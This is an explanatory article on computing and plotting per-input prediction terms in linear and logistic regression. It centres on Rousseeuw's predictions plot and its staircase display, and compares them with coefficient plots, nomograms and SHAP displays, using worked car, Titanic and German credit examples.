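# Plots of Per-Feature Prediction Contributions and Their Correlations

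## What a prediction term is and how to compute it

Many statistical models compute a prediction as a sum. A model of a car's horsepower might start from a constant, then add one amount for the car's top speed and another for its engine size. In linear regression, the most familiar example, each amount is an input's value multiplied by a fixed number. Logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, computes a sum in the same way and then converts it into a probability. Both belong to a family called generalized linear models.

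A *prediction term* is the part of such a prediction that comes from one input, shifted so that it averages zero over the data. Analysts plot prediction terms to see which inputs move the predictions most across a whole dataset, and why the prediction for one case came out high or low. A bank might ask which inputs to its credit-scoring formula make applicants' scores differ most, while a rejected applicant will want to know which inputs lowered her score.

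The statistician Peter Rousseeuw designed a display for both purposes. According to his manual page *predsplot* (2026), he posted it in December 2024 as the "grill plot" and later renamed it the *predictions plot*, and *The American Statistician* published the paper on it in 2026. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2025) distribute the plotting function in *classmap*, a free package for the statistical language R.

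Anyone who has the formula and the input values can compute the prediction terms, without the observed outcomes and without knowing how the formula was derived. That makes the method very general, but it also means that the terms don't show how well the formula predicts. Rousseeuw (2026), in *predsplot_examples*, fits one formula that accounts for 94% of the variance in horsepower across 278 cars and another that accounts for only 61% of the variance in fuel consumption across 251 cars, a difference in fit that nobody could work out from the terms alone.

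### Why coefficients do not rank the inputs

The horsepower formula reads

horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

with top speed in miles per hour, length in metres and displacement (the volume of the engine's cylinders) in cubic centimetres. The constant at the end, −206.9, is the *intercept*: the prediction when every input equals zero. The multipliers are the *coefficients*, or *slopes*. Each one gives the change in predicted horsepower when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay where they are.

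Length has by far the largest coefficient because it is measured in metres, and a metre is a large difference between two cars, whereas a cubic centimetre is a tiny difference between two engines. The original data file gives length in millimetres, and Rousseeuw converts it to metres before fitting. Without that conversion, the coefficient would have been −0.01313, the smallest of the three, and every prediction would have been the same. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, considers this dependence on units the most important disadvantage of raw coefficients, and gives the example of a height whose coefficient grows dramatically when the unit changes from centimetres to metres.

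The coefficient doesn't show how much the input varies. This is usually measured by the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. An input with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 typically moves the prediction up or down by about 20. The standard deviation of the prediction term, or its *spread* for short, is the absolute value of the coefficient times the input's standard deviation. The figures for the horsepower formula are as follows.

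| Input | Coefficient | Standard deviation of the input | Spread of the term (horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 2.466 | 27.7 mph | 68.4 |
| Length | −13.13 | 0.44 m | 5.8 |
| Displacement | 0.06255 | 1,467 cc | 91.8 |

Displacement has the largest spread, followed closely by top speed, and the spread for length is very small. All three spreads are in horsepower, so a reader can compare them directly, and they don't depend on the unit used to measure length.

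*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows the same reversal in a model that predicts the logarithm of hourly wages using data from a 1985 American survey. Union membership, which is either 0 or 1, has the largest coefficient. Age has a coefficient about a quarter as large, but ranges from 18 to 64. Once the tutorial multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input, age, experience and education rank highest.

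Statisticians have long used a close relative of the spread, the *standardized coefficient*, which is the coefficient times the standard deviation of the input, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The division rescales every input by the same factor, so the two measures rank numerical inputs the same way. They also share a weakness as measures of importance. Grömping reports that the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished several kinds of importance and thought researchers seldom wanted to know the kind that standardized coefficients capture. For theoretical importance, the strength of an effect in the world, Achen preferred the raw coefficient wherever the input has a natural scale. Grömping herself objects that scaling by the input's variation introduces an artificial element.

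The objection is strong if someone reads a spread as a fact about cars in general. In a dataset of only sports cars, top speeds would differ less, so the top-speed term would have a smaller spread even though the formula was the same. The objection is much weaker if someone only wants to know how far this formula's predictions move with top speed among these cars, because that answer should depend on these cars.

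Regression software also reports a *t-value* for each coefficient, which is the coefficient divided by its estimated error. Grömping explains that ranking inputs by t-value amounts to ranking them by how much the fit would worsen if each input were dropped in turn. Many readers treat the input with the largest t-value as the most important. In the horsepower formula, the t-values (22.3 for displacement, 18.0 for top speed, and 2.1 for length, ignoring signs) happen to give the same order as the spreads, although they measure something different. Computing t-values requires the observed outcomes, and they tend to grow as the dataset gets larger, whereas spreads stabilize.

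### Numerical inputs

For a numerical input the recipe is one line:

f_j = b_j × (x_j − mean of x_j)

Here x_j is the case's value for input j, b_j is that input's coefficient, and f_j is the prediction term. Subtracting the mean makes the terms average zero, so a positive term means the input raises the case's prediction relative to the average, and a negative term means it lowers it.

The subtraction takes something away from each input's contribution, and the constant has to absorb it. The new constant is the intercept plus each coefficient times the mean of its input. Rousseeuw calls it the *centercept*, and it equals the total prediction when every term has its average value. An article in *Psychological Science*, *The centercept* (2000), had argued for replacing the intercept with this quantity, on the grounds that it is easier to interpret and that researchers can typically estimate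 it more accurately. The horsepower formula makes the case for interpretation by itself. Its intercept describes a car with no length, no engine and no speed, and assigns it −206.9 horsepower. Its centercept is about 219, the average horsepower of the cars in the fit. (In a linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares the centercept always equals the average outcome.)

For example, the first car in the data, an Alfa Romeo, has a top speed of 115 mph, a length of 4.35 metres and a displacement of 1,598 cc. The averages are roughly 132.7 mph, 4.43 metres and 2,504 cc.

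- Top speed: 2.466 × (115 − 132.7) = −43.6
- Length: −13.13 × (4.35 − 4.427) = +1.0
- Displacement: 0.06255 × (1,598 − 2,504) = −56.7

The terms sum to −99.3. Adding the centercept of 219 gives a prediction of about 120 horsepower, while the car has 105. The software's figures would differ slightly because it averages over only the 278 cars with complete records, and the averages above include some cars with missing values.

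Some formulas transform an input before multiplying it by a coefficient, and the term is then computed from the transformed values. For example, one of Rousseeuw's fuel-consumption formulas uses the logarithm of a car's weight. The term for weight is the coefficient times this logarithm, minus the average of that product over the data. It is therefore zero when the logarithm of the weight equals the average logarithm, not when the weight equals the average weight.

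Molnar's *Visual Interpretation* describes an earlier relative of this calculation, the *effect plot*, which draws the coefficient times the value without subtracting the average. Molnar points out that switching a height from metres to centimetres changes the coefficient but not the effects. This holds as long as the two units share a zero. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit would shift all its uncentred effects by the same amount, and the intercept would shift the opposite way to compensate. Centred terms stay the same under both kinds of conversion. The average is still a choice of reference point, and a different choice would change the value of each term but not the total prediction.

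The spreads of the terms do not add up to the spread of the total prediction, even though the terms of a single case add up exactly. In the horsepower formula, the three spreads sum to 166.0, while the total prediction has a spread of 149.2. If the terms were unrelated, the total's spread would be the square root of the summed squares, which is 114.6. The difference between 114.6 and 149.2 comes from *covariance*, which for two prediction terms is the average of their product over all cases. It is positive when the terms tend to be high in the same cases, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The variance of the total (its squared spread) equals the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the covariance of every pair.

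Covariance is in squared units, here squared horsepower, which are hard to judge. Dividing it by the product of the two spreads gives the *correlation*, a unitless number between −1 and 1. The terms for top speed and displacement have a correlation of 0.80, because fast cars usually have large engines and both inputs raise the prediction. This pair accounts for most of the extra spread in the total. Correlation only measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so two terms with a curved relationship can have a correlation near zero.

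### Categorical inputs

A passenger's travel class has no numerical value to multiply, so regression software represents it with *dummy variables*, columns that hold a 1 for cases in a given category and a 0 for all others. One category is the baseline and gets no column. In the survival formula Rousseeuw fits to the *Titanic* passengers, third class is the baseline, and the coefficients are 2.352 for first class and 0.985 for second class.

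These two coefficients belong to the same input, so they form one prediction term. The dummy coefficients that apply to a passenger add up to 2.352 in first class, 0.985 in second and 0 in third. The average of these amounts over all passengers is 0.884. Subtracting it from each amount gives a class term of +1.468 for first class, +0.101 for second and −0.884 for third. The term's spread is the standard deviation of these values over the passengers, so it depends on the number of people in each class as well as the gaps between the values.

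Centring also makes the prediction terms independent of the choice of baseline, which usually depends on how somebody happened to order the categories. If the software had picked first class as the baseline, the coefficients would have been −1.367 for second class and −2.352 for third, instead of two positive numbers. The average effect would then be −1.468, and the third-class term would be −2.352 + 1.468 = −0.884, the same as before.

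A chart of coefficients splits a categorical input across several bars. In scikit-learn's wage example, occupation takes up six bars, one per category, and the reader has to combine them mentally to judge how much occupation matters as a whole. Molnar's effect plot and the predictions plot each show a single distribution for the whole input.

The general rule covers both numerical and categorical inputs and is much older than the predictions plot. In *predict( ..., type="terms")*, a reply to a question on an R mailing list, Lumley (2004) explained that one multiplies a term's coefficients by the corresponding columns of data and centres the result. His example was a formula with nine coefficients but only two terms, one for a flexible curve in a numerical input and one for an input with four categories. The rule works as long as each column belongs to a single input, which is not the case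 for an *interaction*, a joint effect of two inputs.

### Log-odds

Adding contributions directly to a probability can push it above 1 or below 0, so logistic regression adds them on the log-odds scale. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability p therefore has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* gives an example with a 0.8 probability of success. The probability of failure is 0.2, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the log-odds are log(4) ≈ 1.386.

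A probability of one half has log-odds of zero, smaller probabilities have negative log-odds, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. A logistic regression is a linear formula for the log-odds, so its prediction terms are in log-odds too. The terms for numerical and categorical inputs are computed as before. The *total linear prediction* is the sum of all terms plus the centercept, before any conversion into a probability.

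R can compute these terms automatically. The R Project's *Predict Method for GLM Fits* describes an option that returns a table with one row per case and one column per term, and the software may attach the constant to this table. For a yes-or-no outcome, the documentation specifies that predictions on the same scale as these terms are log-odds.

### A Titanic passenger worked by hand

Rousseeuw's survival formula has five inputs: sex, age, the number of siblings and spouses on board, the number of parents and children on board, and travel class. The dataset lists 1,309 passengers, but 263 of them are missing at least one value, usually age, so the coefficients and averages are computed from the other 1,046. If a passenger's age is unknown, neither the age term nor the total can be computed.

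Passenger 1 is Owen Harris Braund, a 22-year-old man who travelled in third class with one sibling or spouse and no parents or children. The table lists his values beside the averages. Sex is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, so its average of 0.371 is the share of women among the passengers. Class has two coefficients, so its row shows the combined dummy effect, which is zero for Braund because he travelled in the baseline class.

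| Input | Braund's value | Average | Coefficient | Prediction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 (male) | 0.371 | 2.557 | −0.948 |
| Age | 22 | 29.88 | −0.0395 | +0.311 |
| Siblings and spouses | 1 | 0.503 | −0.353 | −0.175 |
| Parents and children | 0 | 0.421 | 0.074 | −0.031 |
| Class (dummy effect) | 0 (third) | 0.884 | – | −0.884 |

Braund was 7.88 years younger than the average passenger, and the formula lowers the log-odds of survival by 0.0395 for each additional year of age, so his age term is 7.88 × 0.0395 = 0.311, which raises his predicted chance of survival. All his other terms lower it. Sex (−0.948) and class (−0.884) lower it the most, and they largely explain why his predicted chance was so poor.

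The five terms sum to −1.728. Adding the centercept of −0.495 gives a total linear prediction of −2.224. This is the log-odds L of survival, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts to a probability of 9.8%. Braund died, but his death affects this calculation only through the coefficients, which were estimated from the outcomes of 1,046 passengers, including him.

The centercept converts in the same way to 37.9%, which is the prediction for a hypothetical passenger whose terms are all zero. It may differ from the average of the predicted probabilities because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

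For the same reason, the 9.8% can't be divided among the inputs by converting each term separately. If Braund had travelled without his one sibling or spouse, his log-odds would rise by 0.353 and his chance of survival would go from 9.8% to 13.3%, a gain of less than four percentage points. The same 0.353 would raise a passenger with a 50% chance to 58.7%, more than twice the gain. The term for siblings and spouses has a fixed meaning in log-odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on the other four terms.

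## Plotting every term across the whole dataset

Braund's prediction used five terms. The same calculation for all 1,046 passengers with complete records produces 5,230 numbers, too many to read as a table. The predictions plot shows the distribution of each input's terms along a vertical axis, with the axes side by side on one scale and the total at the right.

### Building the plot

One of Rousseeuw's formulas for fuel consumption is a convenient example because it mixes numerical and categorical inputs. It predicts gallons per mile for 251 cars from their weight, fuel type (diesel or petrol), driven wheels (front, rear or all four) and acceleration, measured as the number of seconds a car takes to reach a set speed.

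Each term has a vertical axis, and all the axes share one scale in gallons per mile, so a centimetre represents the same amount of fuel per mile on the weight axis as on the fuel-type axis. If each axis were stretched to fill the available height, a negligible input would look as influential as an important one. A horizontal line at zero crosses the axes and marks the average contribution of each input.

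The axes run from left to right in order of decreasing spread. Users can switch to the order of the formula, which is useful for comparing plots of the same inputs in two datasets.

Each axis is labeled with values of the input, not of the term. The label for 2,000 kg is at the height of the term for a 2,000 kg car, so a reader can read off a weight's contribution without arithmetic. The coefficient for weight is 0.0000113 gallons per mile for each kilogram, so labels 500 kg apart are 0.0057 apart on the common scale. For a categorical input, each category's name is at the height of its term. The labels are less helpful for a transformed input. If the formula uses the logarithm of weight, the axis shows logarithms, and the reader has to work out that 7.5 means a car of about 1,800 kg.

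An arrowhead at the top of an axis marks a positive coefficient, and one at the bottom marks a negative coefficient. Colour repeats this information, with green for up and brown for down. Categorical inputs are black and have no arrow because their categories have no natural order. The downward arrow for acceleration is easy to misread because acceleration is measured in seconds, so a larger value means a slower car, and slower cars use less fuel.

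The arrows show the sign of each estimated coefficient, but the plot doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. In the *Titanic* formula, the arrow for the number of parents and children points up because the coefficient is 0.074. Its standard error is 0.100, so the data are also compatible with a negative coefficient.

The total is at the far right, slightly apart from the terms, and its labels are in the units of the outcome. For a linear formula, this only requires adding the centercept. For a logistic regression, the labels are probabilities, so they are unevenly spaced. In the *Titanic* plot, the zero line corresponds to 38%. One and two units of log-odds above it correspond to 62% and 82%, and one and two units below it to 18% and 8%. An option replaces the probabilities with log-odds.

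### Reading the fuel-use and Titanic plots

The average car in the data uses 26.0 gallons of fuel per thousand miles. In the same unit, the spreads are 4.49 for weight, 4.33 for acceleration, 4.10 for fuel type and 1.40 for driven wheels, and the total prediction has a spread of 9.78.

The first three spreads are so close that their order means little, but their distributions look very different. The cars are scattered along the weight and acceleration axes, while fuel type has only two bars, with petrol cars (about 62% of the total) at +3.2 gallons and diesels at −5.2. Driven wheels has three categories, but four-wheel drive (+1.5) and rear-wheel drive (+1.2) are so close that their labels nearly coincide, so the axis mainly contrasts them with front-wheel drive (−1.4).

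The *Titanic* plot has a clearer order. All the values below are in log-odds.

| Term | Spread | Arrow | Some positions on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.236 | none | women +1.61, men −0.95 |
| Class | 0.981 | none | first +1.47, second +0.10, third −0.88 |
| Age | 0.569 | down | newborn +1.18, age 60 −1.19 |
| Siblings and spouses | 0.322 | down | none +0.18, three −0.88 |
| Parents and children | 0.062 | up | none −0.03, two +0.12 |
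| Total | 1.670 | none | |

Sex and class account for most of the differences between passengers' predictions, but the plot's axes also show large effects that the list of spreads does not. The gap between a newborn and a 60-year-old is 2.37, almost as large as the gap of 2.56 between women and men. Age has less than half the spread of sex because most passengers were fairly close to the average age of 30. The term for siblings and spouses has a small spread, but a child with three siblings on board gets −0.88, the same penalty as a third-class ticket.

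A serious drawback of this plot is that, by default, the software fits the common scale to the individual terms and cuts off any part of the total outside that scale. According to the manual page, *Make a predictions plot*, showing the full range may make the terms look small. The source code, *R/predsplot.R*, adds a margin of 6% to the range of the terms. Since no *Titanic* term exceeds +1.61, the visible part of the total ends at about +1.9, or a survival probability of about 80%. A first-class woman's sex and class terms alone add up to 1.61 + 1.47 = 3.08, before the other three terms. Almost all first-class women are therefore off the top of the plot, although they have the best predicted chances of survival on the ship. One setting restores them, and it is worth using for readers who care about extreme predictions.

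### Histograms, density curves and bars

The software draws a histogram for most numerical inputs, dividing the range into about 50 intervals. It treats a numerical input with eight or fewer distinct values like a categorical one and draws a bar at each value. Users can replace the histograms, but not the bars, with density curves. In the *Titanic* plot, age and the total become curves, while the other four inputs keep their bars.

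A *density curve* places a small bell curve on every case and adds them up. The width of these bell curves is the *bandwidth*. A large bandwidth merges separate groups into one hump, and a small one produces bumps that reflect only chance. The predictions plot uses R's default rule to choose the bandwidth. R Documentation's *Kernel Density Estimation* says that this rule has remained the default for historical and compatibility reasons, and that "SJ", a rule named after the statisticians Sheather and Jones, would be the better general recommendation. Rousseeuw also draws the *Titanic* plot with half the SJ bandwidth. The bandwidth affects the shapes of the curves but not the spreads, which the software computes directly from the terms.

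The default bandwidth for the *Titanic* ages is roughly three years, so part of each infant's bell curve extends past the position for age zero, where there can't be any passengers. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, list such limits among the weaknesses of density curves, along with oversmoothing. They propose an automatic check in which the software computes, for each case, the share of the area under the curve that lies below that case's value. If the curve fits the data, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch up, the software can warn the user to choose another display. The predictions plot has no such check, though adding one would take little computation.

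The shape of a histogram, by contrast, depends on where its intervals begin and end. *Histogram lies about distribution shape* (2021) presents a symmetric set of numbers whose histogram leans one way when the intervals start at −1.5 and the other way when they start at −0.5. The effect is much weaker with 50 narrow intervals than with the wide ones in that example, but the bars become ragged in small datasets. With 251 cars, each interval holds only about five on average.

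An experiment in *Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests how much these settings matter. Participants had to find the one flawed chart among 20 small charts of 50 points each. The flaw was a spike of identical values, a gap, or a cluster of outliers, and guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The 30 participants whose answers counted found the flaw in 57% of trials with density curves, 48% with rows of semi-transparent dots, and 41% with histograms. The settings mattered at least as much as the type of chart. People found gaps in 7% of trials when histograms had seven bars, the number a common rule recommends, and in 36% when they had 14. Narrow bandwidths made spikes easier to see, while wide ones made outliers easier to see in density curves.

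These percentages don't carry over directly to a plot of a thousand passengers, and no participant in the experiment saw a histogram with 50 bars. The result is still a reason not to rely on a single default curve. Redrawing the plot with half the bandwidth takes seconds, and if a hump splits in two, it is worth checking the histogram.

Two further choices affect how to read the heights in a predictions plot. The software scales each distribution to its own highest point, so a bar on one axis may represent far fewer cases than an equally tall bar on another. It also draws every non-empty bar at least a sixth as tall as the tallest one, which a comment in the code calls a "hack to make outliers visible". This works, but it also makes small groups look more common than they are. Density curves have no such minimum, so a single unusual case can be invisible in them.

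### Spread as a ranking

The spread of a yes-or-no input follows from its coefficient b and the fraction p of cases with a "yes":

spread = |b| × √(p(1 − p))

Suppose a formula for disease risk includes a mutation that 1% of patients carry and that raises the log-odds by 3. The mutation would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 69%, but the spread (standard deviation) of its term across all patients is only 3 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.30. An input that half of the patients share and that raises the log-odds by 0.6 has the same spread, but would raise the same patient's risk from 10% to only 17%.

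The tie is reasonable as a summary of which inputs make predictions differ across the dataset, because the mutation's term is −0.03 for 99% of patients and hardly affects their predictions. But it is badly wrong about which input could change a patient's prediction the most. Other summaries weigh the two inputs differently.

| Summary of the terms | Rare input (1% of cases, b = 3) | Common input (50% of cases, b = 0.6) |
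|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Largest size, ignoring signs | 2.97 | 0.30 |
| Distance from lowest to highest | 3.00 | 0.60 |

The *beeswarm plot*, a popular display from the Python package SHAP, ranks inputs by average size by default. This places the rare input even lower than ranking by spread does. SHAP's documentation notes that this order gives less weight to rare but large effects, and offers the largest size as an alternative. The largest size, however, depends entirely on the most extreme case. The car data originally included a Peugeot 107 listed at 210 kg, which Rousseeuw removed as an error. Such an error can make an axis much longer while barely changing the spread.

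No single number can express both how large an effect is and how many cases it affects. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes this argument for beeswarm plots, using a model of mortality risk in which inputs of low overall importance were extremely important for some individuals. It applies equally to the predictions plot, where the mutation would have a tall bar just below zero and a second bar at +2.97, well away from everything else. The minimum height keeps the second bar visible, but judging frequency by height would suggest that one patient in seven carries the mutation, when only one in a hundred does.

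Formulas with more than eight terms lose this protection. The software keeps the seven terms with the largest spreads and adds up the others into a single term called the "remainder". A rare input with a strong effect is likely to end up there, so users who suspect that such an input exists should raise the limit.

The remainder comes last whatever its spread, and has no labels. It can be large even if the terms in it are small. For example, thirteen uncorrelated terms with a spread of 0.2 each have a combined spread of 0.72, which would put them third in the *Titanic* plot. The April 2026 version of the code also appears to have a bug when it draws density curves. It has no instruction for a remainder with many distinct values, and repeats the distribution from the previous axis. The default histograms don't have this problem.

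### Other designs and the questions they answer

Several older displays use the same ingredients as the predictions plot but suit different questions.

| Design | Question | Distribution of cases | Uncertainty of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient plot | How precisely do the data determine each coefficient? | no | yes |
| Effect plot for one input | What shape is the relationship with this input? | sometimes | often |
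| Box plot of effects | How far do an input's contributions usually range? | in summary | no |
| Nomogram | What is the prediction for this person? | optional | optional |
| Beeswarm plot | Which inputs move the predictions of a complex model, and for which cases? | yes | no |
| Predictions plot | Which inputs make the predictions of a formula differ? | yes | no |

A *coefficient plot* draws each coefficient as a dot, with a line for its confidence interval. Like the coefficients, the plot depends on the units of the features. In Molnar's example, which predicts daily bicycle rentals, temperature has a coefficient close to zero but makes one of the largest contributions. However, a coefficient plot would have shown that the interval for the parents-and-children term in the *Titanic* example includes zero. It is a good idea to print the coefficients and their standard errors next to a predictions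 plot.

A *box plot* draws a box around the middle half of the values, with a line at the median. This suits a numerical input whose distribution has a single peak. For sex in the *Titanic* formula, the box would stretch from −0.95 to +1.61, with the median at its lower edge, even though no passenger has a value between those two. For the mutation, the box would shrink to a line, and all the carriers would overlap in a single dot.

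The name *effect plot* also refers to a plot of the predicted outcome against one input, with the others held fixed. It is the best of these designs for checking a curve. *Visualizing regression model predictions* gives an example that adds the data, adjusted for the other inputs, and shows that a curved term for engine displacement fits better than a straight line. Each plot covers only one input, so comparing inputs requires comparing several plots and their scales.

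*Nomograms* are much older. According to Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, the French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne invented them in 1891 so that people could solve equations graphically. In the medical version, a doctor finds the patient's value on the axis for each input, reads the matching points on a scale at the top, adds them up, and finds the probability for the total at the bottom. Cancer specialists use printed nomograms in daily practice.

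The usual nomogram for logistic regression places the lowest point of every axis at zero to spare the doctor from adding negative numbers, so zero no longer means average. In a *Titanic* model, third class and male sex would both be at zero even though their centred terms differ. Možina and colleagues instead align the axes at the point where an input leaves the overall survival rate unchanged. In their *Titanic* model, which includes the crew, being female is worth 100 points and being male about −30. Their software can also add confidence intervals and bars for the number of cases, which makes the nomogram similar to the predictions plot. Orange's *Nomogram* describes the current version, which can sort the axes by importance and show only the highest-ranking inputs.

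Možina and colleagues recommend comparing the lengths of the axes to find the important inputs. Length is the distance from the lowest term to the highest, so it doesn't depend on how many people are at the ends. In a nomogram of Rousseeuw's *Titanic* formula with ages from 0 to 65, the age axis would be slightly longer than the sex axis (2.57 against 2.56), although the age term has less than half the spread of the sex term. For the rare mutation, though, length is a better warning than spread.

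Beeswarm plots have one row per input, with a dot for every case, and the dots pile up where there are many. They usually show Shapley values, which average the change an input makes over all orders in which inputs can be added. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend these plots to clinical researchers who want to know which variables most affect a model's predictions. They point out that the more common bar charts of importance don't show whether high values of an input raise or lower the risk. A beeswarm plot shows this by colouring each dot by the input's value.

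Colour is less precise than a labelled axis. A reader can see that the dots on the right are mostly older patients, but can't tell 50 from 55. The predictions plot can print the ages because its formula gives everyone of the same age the same age term. In a model where the effect of age depends on other inputs, age may contribute different amounts for two 50-year-olds, so there is no single height at which to print "50".

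## Explaining one case with marked distributions and staircases

Each value of an input has a fixed height on its axis in a predictions plot, so a reader can locate a single case on the plot, even one that wasn't used to fit the formula. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2025) proposes two designs for this. The *marked distribution* highlights the case's term on each axis, and the *staircase display* adds up the terms from left to right. The paper uses loan applications as examples because a bank often has to explain why it refused a loan.

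The dataset contains 1,000 German loans, 700 good and 300 bad, according to R Documentation's *German Credit Data*. Rousseeuw fits a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of a good loan from seven inputs. The table gives the terms for the first two loans in the data, which Rousseeuw prints in his software's examples. The inputs are in the order of the axes, from largest spread to smallest.

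| Input | Case 1 | Term | Case 2 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | radio or television | +0.376 | radio or television | +0.376 |
| Duration | 6 months | +0.466 | 48 months | −0.847 |
| Instalment rate | 4 | −0.251 | 2 | +0.238 |
| Amount | 1,169 marks | +0.196 | 5,951 marks | −0.250 |
| Age | 67 | +0.673 | 22 | −0.290 |
| Sex | female | +0.141 | male | −0.315 |
| Dependants | 1 | +0.030 | 1 | +0.030 |
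| Sum of terms | | +1.633 | | −1.058 |
| Centercept | | 0.960 | | 0.960 |
| Total linear prediction | | 2.593 | | −0.098 |
| Predicted probability of success | | 93.0% | | 47.5% |

Rousseeuw's paper gives misleading descriptions of two of these inputs. He calls the instalment rate an interest rate, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data, defines it as instalments as a percentage of disposable income. He also treats the number of dependants as the number of clients responsible for repaying the loan. According to R Documentation's *german*, it refers to the people the applicant has to provide maintenance for.

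The recorded sex is unreliable too. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) warns of severe errors in the coding information for the widely used version of the data, and nobody can recover the applicants' sex from it with confidence. The terms average zero, so values of +0.141 for women and −0.315 for men imply that 69% of the borrowers were women, which would be surprising for loans made between 1973 and 1975. The two labels may well be swapped. The arithmetic is valid either way, but it is not evidence of how men and women repay loans.

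### Marking a case on the distributions

For a single case, the software turns all the distributions grey and marks the case's term on each axis, in red if it is above average and in blue if it is below. Case 1 is a 67-year-old woman who wants a small loan for six months. Six of her seven terms are red, and the instalment rate is blue. Her total is far up the rightmost axis, at 93%.

The colour shows only the sign of a term. The +0.030 for having one dependant is as red as the +0.673 for age, so the reader has to judge a term's size from its height. Red also marks the terms that favour the applicant here, although many people associate it with risk.

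The grey distributions show how unusual the case is on each input, which a table of terms can't do. Case 1's age term is 2.8 times the spread for age (0.244), so it lies in the thin upper tail. Case 1's purpose term is more than half as large, but the spread for purpose is 0.517, so the term is not unusual. In case 2, the term for the 48-month duration stands out because it is 2.2 spreads below average.

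An unusual value can have little effect on the prediction. An applicant with two dependants instead of one would have a term of about −0.165, more than two spreads below average, because only about 15% of the borrowers have two. Yet the effect on the prediction would be less than half that of buying a television. The size of a contribution is its mark's distance from the zero line. A reader who instead looks for the mark furthest out in its distribution may pick a "main reason" that is not the largest contribution.

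The marks do not show how the terms add up to the total. This hardly matters in case 1, where nearly all the terms have the same sign. But case 2 has three red terms and four blue ones, and a reader would have to sum seven heights to see that the blue terms outweigh the red ones by 1.058.

### Adding the terms as a staircase

The staircase display shows this addition graphically. Each axis moves up or down until its zero is level with the running sum of the terms to its left, and its grey distribution and labels move with it. Each of the case's terms then starts where the previous one ended.

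Case 2 is a 22-year-old man who wants a larger loan for four years. His staircase starts at the zero line, which corresponds to a probability of 72%. The purpose of the loan raises it to +0.376. The duration then causes the largest step in the plot, down to −0.471. The instalment rate raises it to −0.233, and amount, age and sex lower it in turn to −0.484, −0.774 and −1.088. Finally, dependants raise it slightly to −1.058, which corresponds to a probability of 48%.

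The shape of this path depends on the order of the inputs. If the three positive terms came first, the staircase would climb to 83% and then fall to 48%. If the four negative terms came first, it would drop to 32% and then rise to 48%. The first order suggests a strong application that went wrong and the second a weak one that nearly recovered, although the formula, applicant and seven terms are the same. The step lengths also stay the same, as long as the formula has no interactions.

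Ordering the axes by spread gives every applicant the same order, so a loan officer who reads many staircases can learn where to find each feature. The order is still arbitrary for any one applicant. The intermediate heights also have no special meaning, because each one corresponds to a mix of the average applicant and the real one.

The shifted axes also make the terms harder to compare. Two marks at the same height represent equal terms in the marked distribution, but they may represent very different terms in a staircase because their axes have different zeros. The reader has to compare the lengths of the steps instead.

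Rousseeuw considers the choice between the designs a matter of taste, though he acknowledges that the staircase looks busier and depends more on the order of the terms. It seems better to choose based on the applicant's question. An applicant who asks whether a four-year loan is unusual needs to see the distributions on a common scale, while one who doubts that these inputs could produce 48% needs to see the terms added up. Printing the table of terms next to a marked distribution serves both applicants.

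Neither design shows whether the prediction is sensible. One of Rousseeuw's car examples is a diesel Kia Rio, for which the fuel formula predicts 0.00633 gallons per mile, or 158 miles per gallon. That is not credible for an ordinary diesel car, yet the factors that account for it in the staircase all sound reasonable: slow acceleration, a diesel engine, low weight and front-wheel drive. The steps correctly explain how the formula reached its answer, but a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that the answer is right.

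### Waterfall plots, force plots and ExplainD

The staircase closely resembles the *waterfall plot*, a common display in machine learning. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) describes it as a bar chart in which each bar starts where the previous one ends. The first bar starts at the average prediction, and the last ends at the prediction for the case. The bars usually show Shapley values. When a formula adds one term per input and the average case is the reference, the Shapley values equal the prediction terms.

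Waterfall plots order the bars by size for each case separately. For case 2, the order would be duration, purpose, sex, age, amount, instalment rate and dependants. This always puts the most important inputs in the same place, but an input's position may differ between applicants, which makes two applicants harder to compare. The usual waterfall plot also has no distributions, so it can show that a 48-month duration lowers this applicant's prediction by 0.847, but not that duration lowers the prediction this much for few other applicants.

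Lin and Fukuyama give an example from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The total for one person is −6.75 in log-odds, a probability of about 0.1%, and by far the largest contribution comes from the absence of capital gains tax. For outcomes with more than two categories, each input has several contributions instead of one, so bars no longer work. They are replaced with a path through several dimensions, projected onto a flat page. The path still shows contributions as steps that add up, but readers can no longer measure each step against a labelled axis.

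The *force plot* from the SHAP package shows the same sum as one horizontal bar. Red segments, for the inputs that raise the prediction, extend from the left, and blue segments, for those that lower it, extend from the right. They meet at the prediction. In case 2, the red part would run from −0.742 to −0.098, and the blue part from −0.098 to 1.604. It is immediately clear that the blue part is more than twice as long. However, the segments for small terms are too narrow to label, and the average prediction of 0.960 falls inside the blue part, which makes it hard to trace a path from the average to the case.

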